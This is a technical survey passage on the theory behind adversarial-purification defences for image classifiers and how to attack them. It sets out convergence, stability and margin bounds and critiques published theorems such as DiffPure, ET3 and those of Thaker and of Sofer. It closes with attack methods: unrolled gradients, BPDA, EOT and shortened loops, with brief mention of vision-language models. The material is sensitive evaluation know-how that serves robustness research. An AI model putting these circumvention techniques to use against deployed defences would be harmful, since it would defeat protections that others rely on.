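Theorems about typical starting points are too weak here, because in many defences the attacker can choose where the loop starts. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that gradient descent from a random start, with small enough steps, almost surely reaches a local minimum or diverges to infinity, provided that every stationary point other than a local minimum has some direction of downward curvature. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) proves the same kind of result for several other methods. The starting points that lead to such a saddle or peak have measure zero, so a random start has zero probability of being one of them.

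A set of measure zero can still contain points that an attacker can reach. In the double well, the set contains 0, and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move a clean input from 0.1 to 0. The gradient there is zero, so the loop returns 0 unchanged.

A related difficulty is that the loop converges more slowly the closer the input is to 0. With a step size of 0.1, it takes 31 steps to rise above 0.9 when it starts at 0.1, 79 when it starts at 0.001 and 152 when it starts at 0.000001. Every positive input up to about 3.3 converges to 1, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. The proof needs a single number of steps, T, that works for the whole ball, and a theorem that proves convergence for each starting point separately does not provide one.

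These theorems also don't determine which basin an input is in. For defences that search latent codes from random starts, the result must hold for every objective the attacker can create by changing x′.

### Keeping the output stable

Stability limits how far the output moves when the input moves. Even one gradient step can increase the distance between two points. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015), which analyses the stability of training, gives the standard bounds. For an L-smooth function, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ηL. If the function is also convex and η is at most 2/L, the factor is at most 1. Strong convexity brings it below 1 for suitable step sizes.

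With η = 0.01 and L = 100, the general bound doubles with each step, so it allows distances to grow 32-fold after 5 steps and more than a trillion-fold after 40. Actual loops usually stretch distances less than this, but the double well does stretch them near its peak. The rate at which the output changes with the input there is 1.1 to the power T, which is 1.6 after 5 steps, 6.7 after 20 and 45 after 40. More steps bring most inputs closer to a minimum but make the output near the peak less stable.

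*Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) proves a general trade-off in which an algorithm that converges faster has to be less stable. Stability here refers to what happens when one training example is replaced, so the theorem does not apply directly to a purifier that receives an altered image.

When J contains a fidelity term with weight λ, the attacker also changes the objective at every step. Let d_t be the distance between two runs whose received inputs differ by ε. If the whole objective is strongly convex with constant μ and η is at most 1/L, then

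d_(t+1) ≤ (1 − ημ)d_t + ηλε.

The first term shrinks the existing distance and the second adds the new disturbance. They eventually balance at a distance of λε/μ, so the minimum moves by at most Kε, where K = λ/μ. For the convex double well, K = 2, which matches the rate at the boundary.

Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025) study attacks on convex solvers used for tasks such as signal recovery in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*. They describe an attack as a change to the objective that moves its minimum, so the solver still converges as designed, but to the moved minimum. In their simplest case, the solver minimises ‖x′ − As‖² over codes s, where x′ is the attacked input and A is a fixed matrix. An attack of size ε can move the best code by up to ε divided by the smallest singular value of A, which is the least factor by which A stretches any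 code. If that factor is 0.1, the code can move ten times as far as the input.

The classifier receives the image As, so the defence depends on how far As moves. As is the point nearest to x′ in a flat set, so it never moves further than x′ does. The outputs of a deep generator do not form a flat set, so the nearest output can jump. For example, if a generator could produce only −1 and 1, the nearest output would jump by 2 whenever x′ crossed 0.

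The choice of norm can also weaken a stability bound. A bound in the ℓ2 norm has to cover the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget allows, and Sofer and colleagues note that this length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. With 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1, and a budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 length can reach 1.74. Even with K = 1, the proof must allow for an output error of that size.

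### Adding the classifier's margin

Recovery protects the label only within a margin radius r, the distance from the clean input within which the static model's label stays the same.

One way to find such a radius uses the classifier's scores. Suppose the highest score leads all the others by at least m, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most M per unit of distance. The label then stays the same within a distance of m/M. For a deep network, a value of M that provably holds everywhere may be much larger than the rates of change seen in tests, which makes the radius very small.

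### Combining the bounds

Let z*(x′) be the minimum for received input x′, and suppose that recovery is exact for clean inputs, so that z*(x) = x. After T steps, the output differs from z*(x′) by at most cρ^T, where ρ is the convergence factor per step and c covers the largest starting error in the ball. Stability puts z*(x′) within Kε of x. By the triangle inequality,

‖P(x′) − x‖ ≤ cρ^T + Kε.

The label is safe if the right side is below r. When recovery is inexact, the distance between x and z*(x) must also be added.

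With c = 1, ρ = 0.8, ε = 0.25 and r = 0.6, the outcome depends on the number of steps and on K:

| K | Steps | Optimisation error | Effect of the attack | Total | Below 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.08 | No |
| 3 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.76 | No |

For K = 2, eleven steps are enough. For K = 3, no number of steps is enough, because the attack's effect alone exceeds the margin. A "no" means only that the bound does not guarantee the right label; the defence may still give it.

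In the successful case, the static model was already safe, because it gives the same label to everything within 0.6 of the clean input and the attacker can move the input by only 0.25. The same is true whenever K is at least 1, because a margin larger than Kε is then also larger than ε.

K cannot be below 1 everywhere for a purifier that leaves two different clean images unchanged. The distance between those images is the same before and after purification, so if the purifier shrinks distances on one part of the line between them, it has to stretch them on another. For example, the convex double well leaves −1 and 1 in place, with a rate of ½ at both points and 2 halfway between them.

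A useful proof can still bound the stretching in the ball around one image. Suppose the clean input is 1, the budget is 0.5, and the static model switches from "negative" to "positive" at 0.6. An attacker can fool it by submitting 0.5. The convex double well with λ = 2 moves 0.5 to 0.68 and 1.5 to 1.21, and every input between them ends up between those two values. All of these outputs are above 0.6, so the minimum has the right label for every input in the ball. But with a step size of 0.1, the loop needs four steps to carry 0.5 past 0.6, so a three-step version would still return the wrong label.

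A proof could also use a margin that covers only the images the purifier can produce. A static model might be reliable on every image a generator can produce even if it is fragile on arbitrary pixel patterns, which is why some defences project images onto a generator's range. The proof then has to show that the projection is stable and that the optimisation loop reaches it.

### Allowing for randomness

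In defences with random steps, such as ScoreOpt, the bound needs another term for the noise. If each step adds an error of up to s, the contraction keeps the accumulated error below s/(1 − ρ), which is 0.1 for ρ = 0.8 and s = 0.02. In the example with K = 2, the attack alone contributes 0.5, so the noise can bring the total up to the radius of 0.6, and extra steps no longer help.

Many theorems about noisy optimisation bound only the average error, which is a weak basis for claims about labels. Suppose the average distance from the clean image is at most 0.51 and the margin radius is 0.6. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the distance reaches 0.6 is at most 0.51/0.6, so the output could still fall outside the radius in up to 85% of runs.

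A small failure rate may also be too high if the attacker can try again. If each run independently has a 1% chance of mislabelling a given attacked image, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The claim therefore has to specify whether it covers a single run, a vote over many runs or repeated attempts.

### Robustness without a convergence guarantee

Meeting all seven requirements would be enough for robustness, but a defence can be robust without any convergence guarantee. The double well with a step size of 1.1 is an example. Each step replaces z with z(2.1 − 1.1z²), and almost every positive start below 1.38 leads to values that alternate between about 0.81 and 1.12.

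The label, however, never changes. If z lies between 0 and 1.38, the next value lies between 0 and 1.12, so all later values are positive. For a clean input of 1 and a budget of 0.3, every point in the ball therefore keeps the label "positive" after any number of steps. The proof consists of finding an interval that contains the ball, that the loop cannot leave, and that has only one label.

A defence with a fixed number of steps is a single function, so a proof can bound its output directly without establishing whether further steps would converge. Randomised smoothing also requires no assumption about convergence, since it certifies the label from a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

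## The theorems that exist and what they assume

Each published theorem on these defences covers part of the process from update rule to predicted label. Some prove that the optimisation loop converges but assume that it converges to the clean image. Others cover a single step, or compare the distributions of clean and attacked images.

### Separating an image from its attack

Thaker and colleagues want their loop to do more than clean the image. It should also identify the kind of attack, a task they call reverse engineering of deceptions. They assume that the received image is the sum of two parts:

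x′ = G(z) + Dc.

G is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), as in Defense-GAN, and G(z) is the clean image. D is a dictionary of known attack patterns, one per column, and c gives the amount of each pattern in the perturbation. In the experiments, the columns are attacks on 200 training images per class under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, grouped into blocks by class and norm. The attack is meant to be block-sparse, with only a few blocks contributing to it.

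The loop minimises

‖x′ − G(z) − Dc‖² + λh(c),

where h is a penalty that favours using few blocks. It runs as follows.

1. Find a starting code z by running Defense-GAN's search on the received image.
2. Take a gradient step on z while holding c fixed.
3. Take a gradient step on c, then shrink every block and set the weakest ones to zero.
4. After 500 rounds, classify G(z), and read off the attack type from the block that best explains the remainder.

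The main theorem concerns the version without the penalty. Suppose that some pair (z*, c*) reproduces x′ exactly, and let d_k be the distance from the current pair to that one after k rounds. Let ρ be the largest curvature of the loss and −κ its most negative curvature. Then

d_(k+1)² ≤ (1 − 4η²μ²(3/4 − ηρ/2) + 4ηκ) d_k².

When the factor in brackets is below 1, the distance shrinks geometrically, which optimisation theorists call linear convergence. The theorem needs four assumptions:

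- The generator's activation functions are smooth and twice differentiable. This allows the sigmoid and softplus functions but excludes the common ReLU, which has a kink at zero.
- At every point the loop visits, the gradient is at least μ times as long as the distance to (z*, c*). This is the local error bound.
- μ is larger than about 1.9√(ρκ).
- The step size lies in a window around 3/(4ρ), so steps can be too small as well as too large.

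The local error bound is the most important assumption because it rules out every stationary point on the path except the target, so the loop cannot get stuck. In the double well, the gradient divided by the distance to the minimum at 1 is z(z + 1). This ratio is 0.11 at a start of 0.1 and increases towards the minimum, so the error bound holds along the whole path. However, the third assumption fails because the curvature near the peak is too negative. Even if we measure curvature only between the start and the minimum, the theorem covers only starts from about 0.55 up to 1. The curvature is already positive above 0.58, so in this example the theorem covers barely more starts than convex theory does.

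No separate condition restricts the starting point, but whether the assumptions about the path hold depends on where the loop starts. For generators whose weights behave like random matrices, Thaker and colleagues derive the error bound from earlier work. The loop must then start away from zero and away from a small region around a negative multiple of the solution, where a false stationary point lies. The requirement on the weights is severe, with one version allowing a departure from random behaviour of at most 1/d⁹⁰, where d is the length of the latent code (about 8 × 10⁻²⁸ for d = 2). The derivation also guarantees a downhill direction only outside a small ball around the solution, but the loop has to enter that ball to converge.

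Thaker and colleagues conjecture that the error bound also holds for trained generators, which are far from random, partly because searches of this kind work well in practice. They leave a proof to future work.

They could measure μ only on synthetic data, where they knew the true pair. With a random one-layer generator, the loop reached the right answer for all ten test inputs. A generator with weights along two perpendicular directions gave an average μ of 0.013, and adding a little random noise to the weights raised it to 2.17. The theorem depends on the smallest μ along the path, which can be lower than the average. These tests also used leaky ReLU, an activation function whose kink the first assumption rules out.

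With μ = 0.013, the theorem guarantees little. If ρ is 1, κ must be below 0.00005, so the theorem applies only if the loss has almost no negative curvature. Even with κ = 0, the theorem's best factor is 1 − μ²/ρ², and halving the squared distance would take about 4,100 rounds.

#### Which pair the loop finds

Reaching (z*, c*) recovers the clean image only if no other pair fits equally well. For MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, D has 6,000 columns and an image has 784 pixel values. If those columns span the space of images, adding the right combination of these attack patterns to any generated image reproduces the attacked image exactly. A generated 7 can then fit an attacked 1 with zero loss. The true pair also has zero loss, so minimising the loss cannot determine which digit was the original.

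The penalty is meant to break such ties in favour of explanations that use few blocks. Thaker and colleagues prove a weaker result for the penalised problem: if the penalty is convex, η = 1/ρ and a variant of the PL condition holds along the path, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/(2ρ) per round. They point out that the minimiser of the penalised loss need not be the pair that reproduces x′. The version they ran on real images is therefore guaranteed to converge globally under these assumptions, but it has no recovery guarantee.

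Uniformity is missing as well, because each received image has its own loss surface, path and μ. Neither theorem deals with the classifier's margin.

#### The earlier linear result

In *Reverse engineering ℓp attacks* (2022), the same three researchers had used a dictionary for the clean image as well. The model was x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a, with a block-sparsity penalty on both lists of coefficients. That objective is convex, so it has no false local minima, and they could prove conditions under which the method identifies the correct blocks. However, the model requires the images of each class to lie in a linear subspace, where any weighted sum of two of them is also an image of that class. This is a crude assumption, since the sum of two photographs of cats is rarely a photograph of a cat.

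The GAN model fits real images better, as the results show. Each figure is the average accuracy (%) over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Image label, no defence | Image label, linear model | Image label, GAN | Attack type, linear model | Attack type, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.7 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 51.9 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 8 | 23.7 | 66.3 | 33.3 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 0 | 17 | 78 | 37.7 | 56 |

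The attacks used PGD on the classifier alone, ignoring the loop. Under the ℓ∞ attack on MNIST, a network adversarially trained for that norm scored 90.3%, compared with 75.3% for the GAN method. The GAN method also lowered clean accuracy on MNIST from 99% to 94%.

On CIFAR-10, the search usually ended at an image of the correct class even when it started from an image of another class. Thaker and colleagues took this as a sign of a benign loss surface, but again, nobody had designed the test images to mislead the search. The results on attack type were weaker. This may be because the claim that training attacks can represent a new attack holds only for fully connected, locally linear networks, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was convolutional.

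### A convex problem with a fragile answer

The linear model makes the optimisation easy, but an exact solution to an easy problem can still be fragile. The least-squares problem from Sofer and colleagues, minimising ‖x′ − As‖² over codes s, is the example already mentioned. When A has more rows than columns, the solution has a formula:

s* = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀx′.

An attack δ therefore adds (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀδ to the answer. In the worst direction, this change has length ε times the norm of (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. Sofer and colleagues state this length as a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve under any ℓp budget with p ≥ 2. The printed inequality squares only its left side, but the proof supports it with both sides squared or neither. The solver meets the first two requirements of a robustness proof because it finds the only minimum exactly. Its stability still depends entirely on A, and the norm of (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ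 can be arbitrarily large.

A second proposition gives an upper bound for solvers that stop after T steps. It covers objectives of the form

½‖x′ − As‖² + wφ(s),

where φ is a convex regulariser, such as a penalty for non-zero entries, and w is its weight. The solver alternates a gradient step on the first term with a proximal step, which adjusts the result to reduce φ. A proximal step never pushes two points further apart, so any stretching comes from the gradient steps. With a constant step size η and M = I − ηAᵀA, two inputs that differ by ε lead to answers that differ by at most Cε, where

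C = η‖A‖(1 + ‖M‖ + ‖M‖² + … + ‖M‖^(T−1)).

Suppose that A stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.1, that η = 1, and that there is no regulariser. We can then compare the bound with the exact worst case.

| Steps | Bound C | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 33 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 |

The bound is up to ten times too loose, but it has the right trend. The solver becomes more sensitive as it approaches convergence, and when stopped after 40 steps it is a third as sensitive as at convergence.

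This proposition comes closer to a usable robustness result than most convergence theorems, because it holds for every input and for the number of steps the solver actually takes. It would certify a label if combined with a recovery bound for the clean input and a margin. However, it assumes a matrix and a convex regulariser, whereas purifiers use nonlinear generators and non-convex image priors.

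The bound also weakens when A has fewer rows than columns. M then leaves some directions unchanged, so ‖M‖ is at least 1 and C grows with every step. The main experiment is such a case, with 256 measurements (rows) and 1,500 unknowns (columns), so the first proposition, which requires more rows than columns, does not apply to it.

#### Training the solver

As a remedy, Sofer and colleagues use deep unfolding, which treats the solver as a neural network with each step as a layer. They fix the number of steps and make each layer's matrices, step size and regularisation weight trainable. They then train these parameters on attacked inputs, as in adversarial training, without changing the sequence of operations.

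The first task, sparse recovery, was to find a vector with five non-zero entries among 1,500. Changing each measurement by at most 0.025 made the standard solver, ISTA, converge more slowly and to a substantially different vector, although the original and changed measurements looked almost identical when plotted. In 1,200 random trials per setting, two solvers for the same objective were both vulnerable, with small differences between them.

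A five-step version of ISTA with ordinary training was more sensitive to attack than ISTA run to convergence, so limiting the number of steps did not protect it. Adversarial training made the five-step version less sensitive than either of these. The resulting loss of accuracy on clean inputs was about a tenth of the damage that attacks caused. Adversarial training also lowered the bound C, although the training objective had no term for this. For a second solver, ADMM, ordinary training of a six-step version reduced sensitivity, and adversarial training reduced it further.

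Sofer and colleagues also tested attacks on methods for two non-convex problems. The first method splits photographs of a person's face into a shared expressionless image and a set of expressions. Attacks that were hard to see in the photographs blurred the mouth and eyes in the output. In the second problem, a transmitter adjusts its antennas to send data to four receivers. A perturbation of size 0.15 lowered the data rate as much as raising the noise power by more than 50%.

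None of these tasks produces a class label, so the experiments measure how far an answer moves but not whether a classifier would be fooled. They also don't show how a solver trained against one attack would perform against a stronger one.

### One step towards the right label

The title of the paper on ET3, the energy-minimising defence from Mirza and colleagues, includes the word "provable". The word refers to a theorem about labels that covers a single gradient step at a single input. The theorem does not cover convergence.

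The classifier in the theorem has two labels. Let f_y be its score for the true label and f_w its score for the wrong one, with gradients g_y and g_w and softmax probabilities p_y and p_w. One step of ET3 adds

z = α(p_y g_y + p_w g_w)

to the image. Both scores tend to rise, and the defence succeeds if f_y overtakes f_w. Suppose that the attacked input has a true score m below the wrong one, and let R be the largest distance that ET3 may move the image. The theorem guarantees the right label under these conditions:

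- Both scores are exactly linear within distance R of the received image.
- R is larger than 2m/‖g_y‖.
- p_y‖g_y‖ is more than C times p_w‖g_w‖, where C > e^m · R‖g_y‖/(R‖g_y‖ − 2m).
- The step size is α = R/(p_y(1 + 1/C)‖g_y‖).

The third condition is the most demanding. Because the wrong label is e^m times as probable as the true one, the condition requires g_y to be more than e^(2m) times as long as g_w, even when R is very large. This is stricter than necessary, since a direct calculation in the same linear model shows that a ratio above e^m is enough when R is large.

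| Lag m of the true score | Probability of the wrong label | Gradient ratio the theorem requires | Ratio by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 55 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 403 | 20 |

Either way, the more confident the attacked classifier is in the wrong label, the more lopsided its gradients must be. Suppose m = 1, R = 1, and the gradients g_y and g_w are perpendicular, with g_y of length 4. If g_w has length 0.25, a step of length 1 turns the correct label's lag of 1 into a lead of 2.9. If g_w also has length 4, the same rule raises the wrong label's score faster, and the lag grows to 3.4.

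Mirza and colleagues argue that attacked images tend to satisfy the condition. An attacker lowers the true score by moving the image against the score's gradient, and is most successful where that gradient is large. ET3 then moves the image back along the same gradient. They support this argument with measurements on an adversarially trained classifier and examples of simple networks that theorists have proved robust.

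The argument relies on a favourable asymmetry between the gradients of the two scores, which good predictions alone do not imply. The classifier's labels and probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so we can add the same function of the image to both without changing any prediction. Doing so changes both gradients and hence their ratio. If the two scores are always opposites, f_w = −f_y, the gradients are equally long and ET3 only strengthens whichever label is ahead, like the anti-adversary layer described earlier. Adversarial training may well produce the asymmetry that the argument needs.

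A less serious problem is that the size of the theorem's step, though not its direction, depends on the true label, which the defender does not know. For a mislabelled input in the linear model, a step of the full distance R works at least as well as the theorem's step. ET3 takes such a step whenever α is large enough to carry the image out of the permitted ball, because it then pulls the image back to the edge.

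The theorem would extend to a whole perturbation ball if the scores were linear throughout the ball and for a distance R beyond it. The gradients would then be the same everywhere, and checking the condition at the point where the true score lags most would be enough. Nobody can assume this linearity of a deep network. Without it, the conditions need separate verification at every point the attacker could choose, and an attacker who knows about ET3 can look for points where g_w is the longer gradient.

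The defence in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It usually takes two steps instead of one and often has to choose among far more than two labels. Mirza and colleagues write in the supplement that their tests against defence-aware attacks on LLaVA validate the theory. Those tests fit the expectation that ET3 works best on an encoder that is already robust, but they measure captions and answers to questions, not whether the gradient condition held for the images.

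### Noise that brings populations together

DiffPure, the best-known purifier based on diffusion models, adds Gaussian noise to the received image up to a chosen level and then runs the diffusion model's denoising process to produce a clean-looking image. It has no inner objective to minimise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) supports the method with two theorems that a hurried reader could mistake for a convergence guarantee and a recovery guarantee.

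In Theorem 3.1, p_t is the distribution of clean images after noising for a time t, and q_t is the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. According to the theorem, the KL divergence between p_t and q_t falls as t increases, until the two distributions are equal. Nie and colleagues conclude that the noise gradually removes the effect of the perturbation.

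Unlike the other results, this holds for every attack, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence. However, the theorem's conclusion is about populations and ignores labels. Suppose that clean inputs are either 0.1 or −0.1, equally often, and that the sign is the label. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can flip the sign of every input. The attacked population is then identical to the clean one, so the KL divergence is zero before anyone adds noise, but every input now looks like a member of the other class.

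The theorem also gives no rate at which noise brings the clean and attacked images together, and at moderate noise levels they may remain easy to distinguish. Noising multiplies the image by √α and adds noise with variance 1 − α to each pixel value. The usual budget allows a CIFAR-10 attack an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. For an attack of that length, an observer who knows both the clean image and its attacked version can tell which of them a noisy copy came from 99.5% of the time at α = 0.9 and 81% of the time at α = 0.5. The theorem does not cover the denoising stage, so it does not apply to the image that the classifier receives.

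Theorem 3.2 does concern a single image and has the form of a recovery guarantee. If the network that guides the denoising has outputs of bounded size, then with a chosen probability

‖P(x′) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + (noise term) + (denoising term).

Both extra terms are zero without noise and grow as the noise level rises. The bound is therefore never smaller than ‖δ‖, the distance between the clean and attacked images before purification, and is smallest when the defence does nothing. For a CIFAR-10 image at α = 0.9 and a probability of 95%, the noise term alone is about 27, while ‖δ‖ is at most 1.74.

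Nie and colleagues use the two theorems to explain a trade-off. More noise removes more of the perturbation but preserves less of the content that determines the label, so the best noise level should lie in between. Their experiments support this, and it is a reasonable guide for tuning. But neither theorem identifies the best level or guarantees that any level gives the right label for a particular attacked image.

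### Samplers that forget their input

The same trade-off appears in its sharpest form when a sampler really does have a convergence guarantee. Nie and colleagues mention several defences, among them one by Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021), that purify attacked images by running Langevin dynamics on an energy-based model. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with fresh noise e_t at every step:

z_(t+1) = z_t − η∇J(z_t) + √(2ητ) e_t.

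The temperature τ sets the strength of the noise. Under mild conditions on J, and with small steps, the distribution of z_t approaches the same fixed distribution from any starting point, with density proportional to exp(−J(z)/τ). This is a global convergence guarantee for a non-convex objective, which plain gradient descent lacks.

For a purifier, that guarantee is useless at the limit, because a fully converged sampler returns a random natural image unrelated to its input. Neither the attacker's perturbation nor the original content affects the result, so the output is stable but completely fails the recovery requirement. With ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right 10% of the time.

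A defence of this kind must therefore stop while the sampler's state still depends on the class of its input. This is possible if the sampler mixes slowly, moving quickly within a low-energy region but rarely between regions. In the double well with τ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a run settles near a minimum within a few dozen steps, but by a standard estimate it takes about 6,600 steps on average to cross to the other side. The chance that a run starting at 1 still has the label "positive" falls as follows.

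| Steps | Chance of keeping the label |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 98% |
| 1,000 | About 87% |
| 10,000 | About 52% |

The useful period begins when the sampler settles in a region and ends when it crosses into another. Its length depends on the energy barriers between classes, which an ordinary convergence theorem for the sampler does not describe. Slow mixing also does not ensure that the boundary between the regions is in the right place. With the same settings, a clean input of 0.1 settles on the positive side in about 67% of runs, and an attacked input of −0.1 does so in about 33%. The noise makes the sharp basin boundary gradual, but the attack still changes the more likely label.

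## How to attack a defence that contains an optimisation loop

Without a complete proof, the evidence for claims about these defences comes mainly from testing them with attacks. The usual tools are poorly suited to this. AutoAttack was designed for static models, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes models that optimise during inference, as Croce and colleagues point out. Testers therefore have to build an attack for each defence.

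### Two nested problems

The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the classification loss L of the defended system as large as possible:

maximise L(f(P(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here P(x + δ) is z_T, the point that the defence's loop reaches from z_0 = x + δ. The attacker chooses δ at the outer level, and the defence responds at the inner level by lowering J. The attacker cares only about where the loop ends, not about the value of J.

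The attacker has to run the full loop for each perturbation they try. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) proposes a purifier similar to ScoreOpt that combines denoised images from several noise levels. The paper's main attack on this purifier takes 20 steps and averages 20 runs of the purifier at each step. Each run has 20 iterations, so attacking a single image takes 8,000 iterations.

### The gradient through the loop

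A gradient attack needs to know how the loss changes when the received image changes. The loss depends on z_T, which depends on z_(T−1), and so on back to the received image. One step of the loop has the derivative

∂z_(t+1)/∂z_t = I − ηH_t,

where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian of J at z_t, the matrix of its second derivatives. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient is

(I − ηH_0)(I − ηH_1) … (I − ηH_(T−1)) ∇L(z_T).

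The unrolled gradient is computed by differentiating through every step of the defence's optimisation loop, which involves a Hessian at each step. For a CIFAR-10 image, each Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, but software can multiply it by a vector without building the full matrix. Memory is the larger problem, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step.

If the received image also appears in J, each step contributes another term. With a fidelity term (λ/2)‖z − x′‖², the derivative D_t of z_t with respect to x′ follows

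D_(t+1) = (I − ηH_t)D_t + ηλI.

When a defence searches latent codes from a random start, z_0 does not depend on the received image, so the whole gradient comes from extra terms of this kind.

A tester can easily lose these second derivatives by accident. In PyTorch, the function that computes the inner gradient returns it as a constant unless the programmer sets create_graph. Without it, every factor I − ηH_t becomes I. The loop still changes the image, but the attacker computes the gradient as if that change did not depend on the input. In a latent-code search the error is worse, because the computed gradient is exactly zero.

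A two-dimensional example shows why an attacker who treats the inner gradient as constant is testing an easier defence than the real one. Suppose the defence runs gradient descent on J(z₁, z₂) = z₂²/2 with a step size of 0.1. Each step leaves z₁ unchanged and multiplies z₂ by 0.9, so 0.5% of z₂ remains after 50 steps. The classifier labels a point by the sign of z₁ + 3z₂, the clean input is (0.2, 0), and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

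With the inner gradient held constant, the attacker's gradient is proportional to (1, 3), so the attack mostly changes the second coordinate and submits about (0.12, −0.24). The loop erases nearly all of the second coordinate, and the label stays "positive". The unrolled gradient is proportional to (1, 0.015), so an attack that uses it changes almost only the first coordinate, submits about (−0.05, 0) and flips the label. A test using only the first attack would have counted this input as safe.

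Wesego and Rooshenas found the same kind of error in the published tests of CLIPure, a defence that uses CLIP to purify images. When they restored the missing derivatives, CLIPure's robust accuracy fell from about 90% to zero.

### When the exact gradient vanishes

A correct gradient can also mislead. In the double well (z² − 1)²/4 with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the derivative by 1.1 − 0.3z². This factor is 1.1 at the peak and 0.8 at the minima. The table shows a run that starts at z = 0.1.

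| Steps | Output | Derivative of the output with respect to the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.570 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 0.986 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.0000005 |
| 200 | 1.000 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

After 200 steps, inputs of 0.10 and 0.11 lead to outputs that differ by roughly 10⁻¹⁸, too little for double-precision arithmetic to register. Yet lowering the input from 0.10 by just over 0.1 moves it across the peak at 0 and flips the label. At the peak, the derivative is about 190 million. The attacker's loss is flat almost everywhere, with a cliff at 0, and the rest gets flatter as the loop converges better. Good convergence of the inner loop can therefore leave a gradient attack without a useful gradient, even though the classifier is no more robust.

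Many ℓ∞ attacks use only the sign of each component of the gradient. In one dimension, even a tiny derivative keeps the correct sign unless the computer rounds it to zero, so such an attack would still succeed here.

Attacks with an ℓ2 budget are more exposed, because they use the gradient's direction. Add a second coordinate with a shallow valley, so that

J(z₁, z₂) = (z₁² − 1)²/4 + 0.05z₂²,

and let the label be the sign of z₁ + 0.1z₂. The derivative along the second coordinate shrinks by only 1% per step and is still 0.13 after 200 steps. From a clean input of (0.1, 0), the exact gradient points almost entirely along the second coordinate. An attack with a budget of 0.2 submits (0.1, −0.2), which the loop carries to about (1, −0.03), and the label survives. If the tester treats the inner gradient as constant, the attack moves mainly along the first coordinate and succeeds. In the previous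 example, the same simplification made the attack fail.

Random restarts would make the exact attack work in this small example, because about a fifth of the points in the attacker's disc lie beyond the peak. But with 3,072 coordinates, a random starting point has practically no chance of lying beyond a boundary halfway to the edge of the ball.

The gradient vanishes when the loop converges to an isolated minimum whose position does not depend on the input. Convergence alone does not make it vanish. In the convex version of the double well, for example, the derivative converges to 2/(3z² + 1).

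### Replacing the backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in 2018. It runs the defence unchanged but replaces the defence's derivative with that of a simpler function, usually the identity. With the identity function, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains, the attacker takes the gradient at the purified image and applies it directly to the image the defence received. This saves time and memory, and it works well if purification changes the image only slightly and changes neighbouring inputs in similar ways.

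For a loop of plain gradient steps that starts at the received image, BPDA with the identity gives the same gradient as the programming error of treating the inner gradients as constants, so the attack may also waste its budget on changes that the loop removes. Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA can be weaker against procedures with many iterations, and they use several variants of BPDA.

Croce and colleagues attacked a purifier by Shi and colleagues (2020) by averaging the gradients at the intermediate and final images, which pushes the whole sequence of images towards a wrong label. Against the defence that adds optimised offsets to each layer's output, they treated the finished offsets as constants and differentiated only the final classification. Its designers had argued that an adaptive attack would have to drive the offsets to zero. Croce and colleagues replied that the defence could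 also fail with non-zero offsets, and their attack confirmed this.

A tester can also approximate derivatives only for the operations that lack useful ones. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) defends vision-language models by smoothing and slightly shifting the image, without an optimisation loop. One of its filters averages only neighbouring pixels whose values lie within a threshold of each other, and this yes-or-no rule has no useful derivative. The paper's adaptive test is a "mixed-gradient" form of BPDA, which can keep exact derivatives for the other operations.

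A third option is to differentiate through a shorter loop. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, use the fact that a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. They compute exact gradients through the short version and use them to attack the long one. They prefer this to the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards to reconstruct the gradient. The adjoint gradient is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. Gradients through the short version produced a much stronger attack on DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues had tested with the adjoint method.

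### Averaging over the defence's randomness

If a defence draws random noise, the direction of its gradient may change from run to run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) runs the defence several times on the same input and averages the gradients. The random error in the average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Croce and colleagues used between 4 and 200 runs per attack step, depending on the defence. Lee and Kim used 20 runs at each of 200 steps, or 4,000 runs of the purifier for every image.

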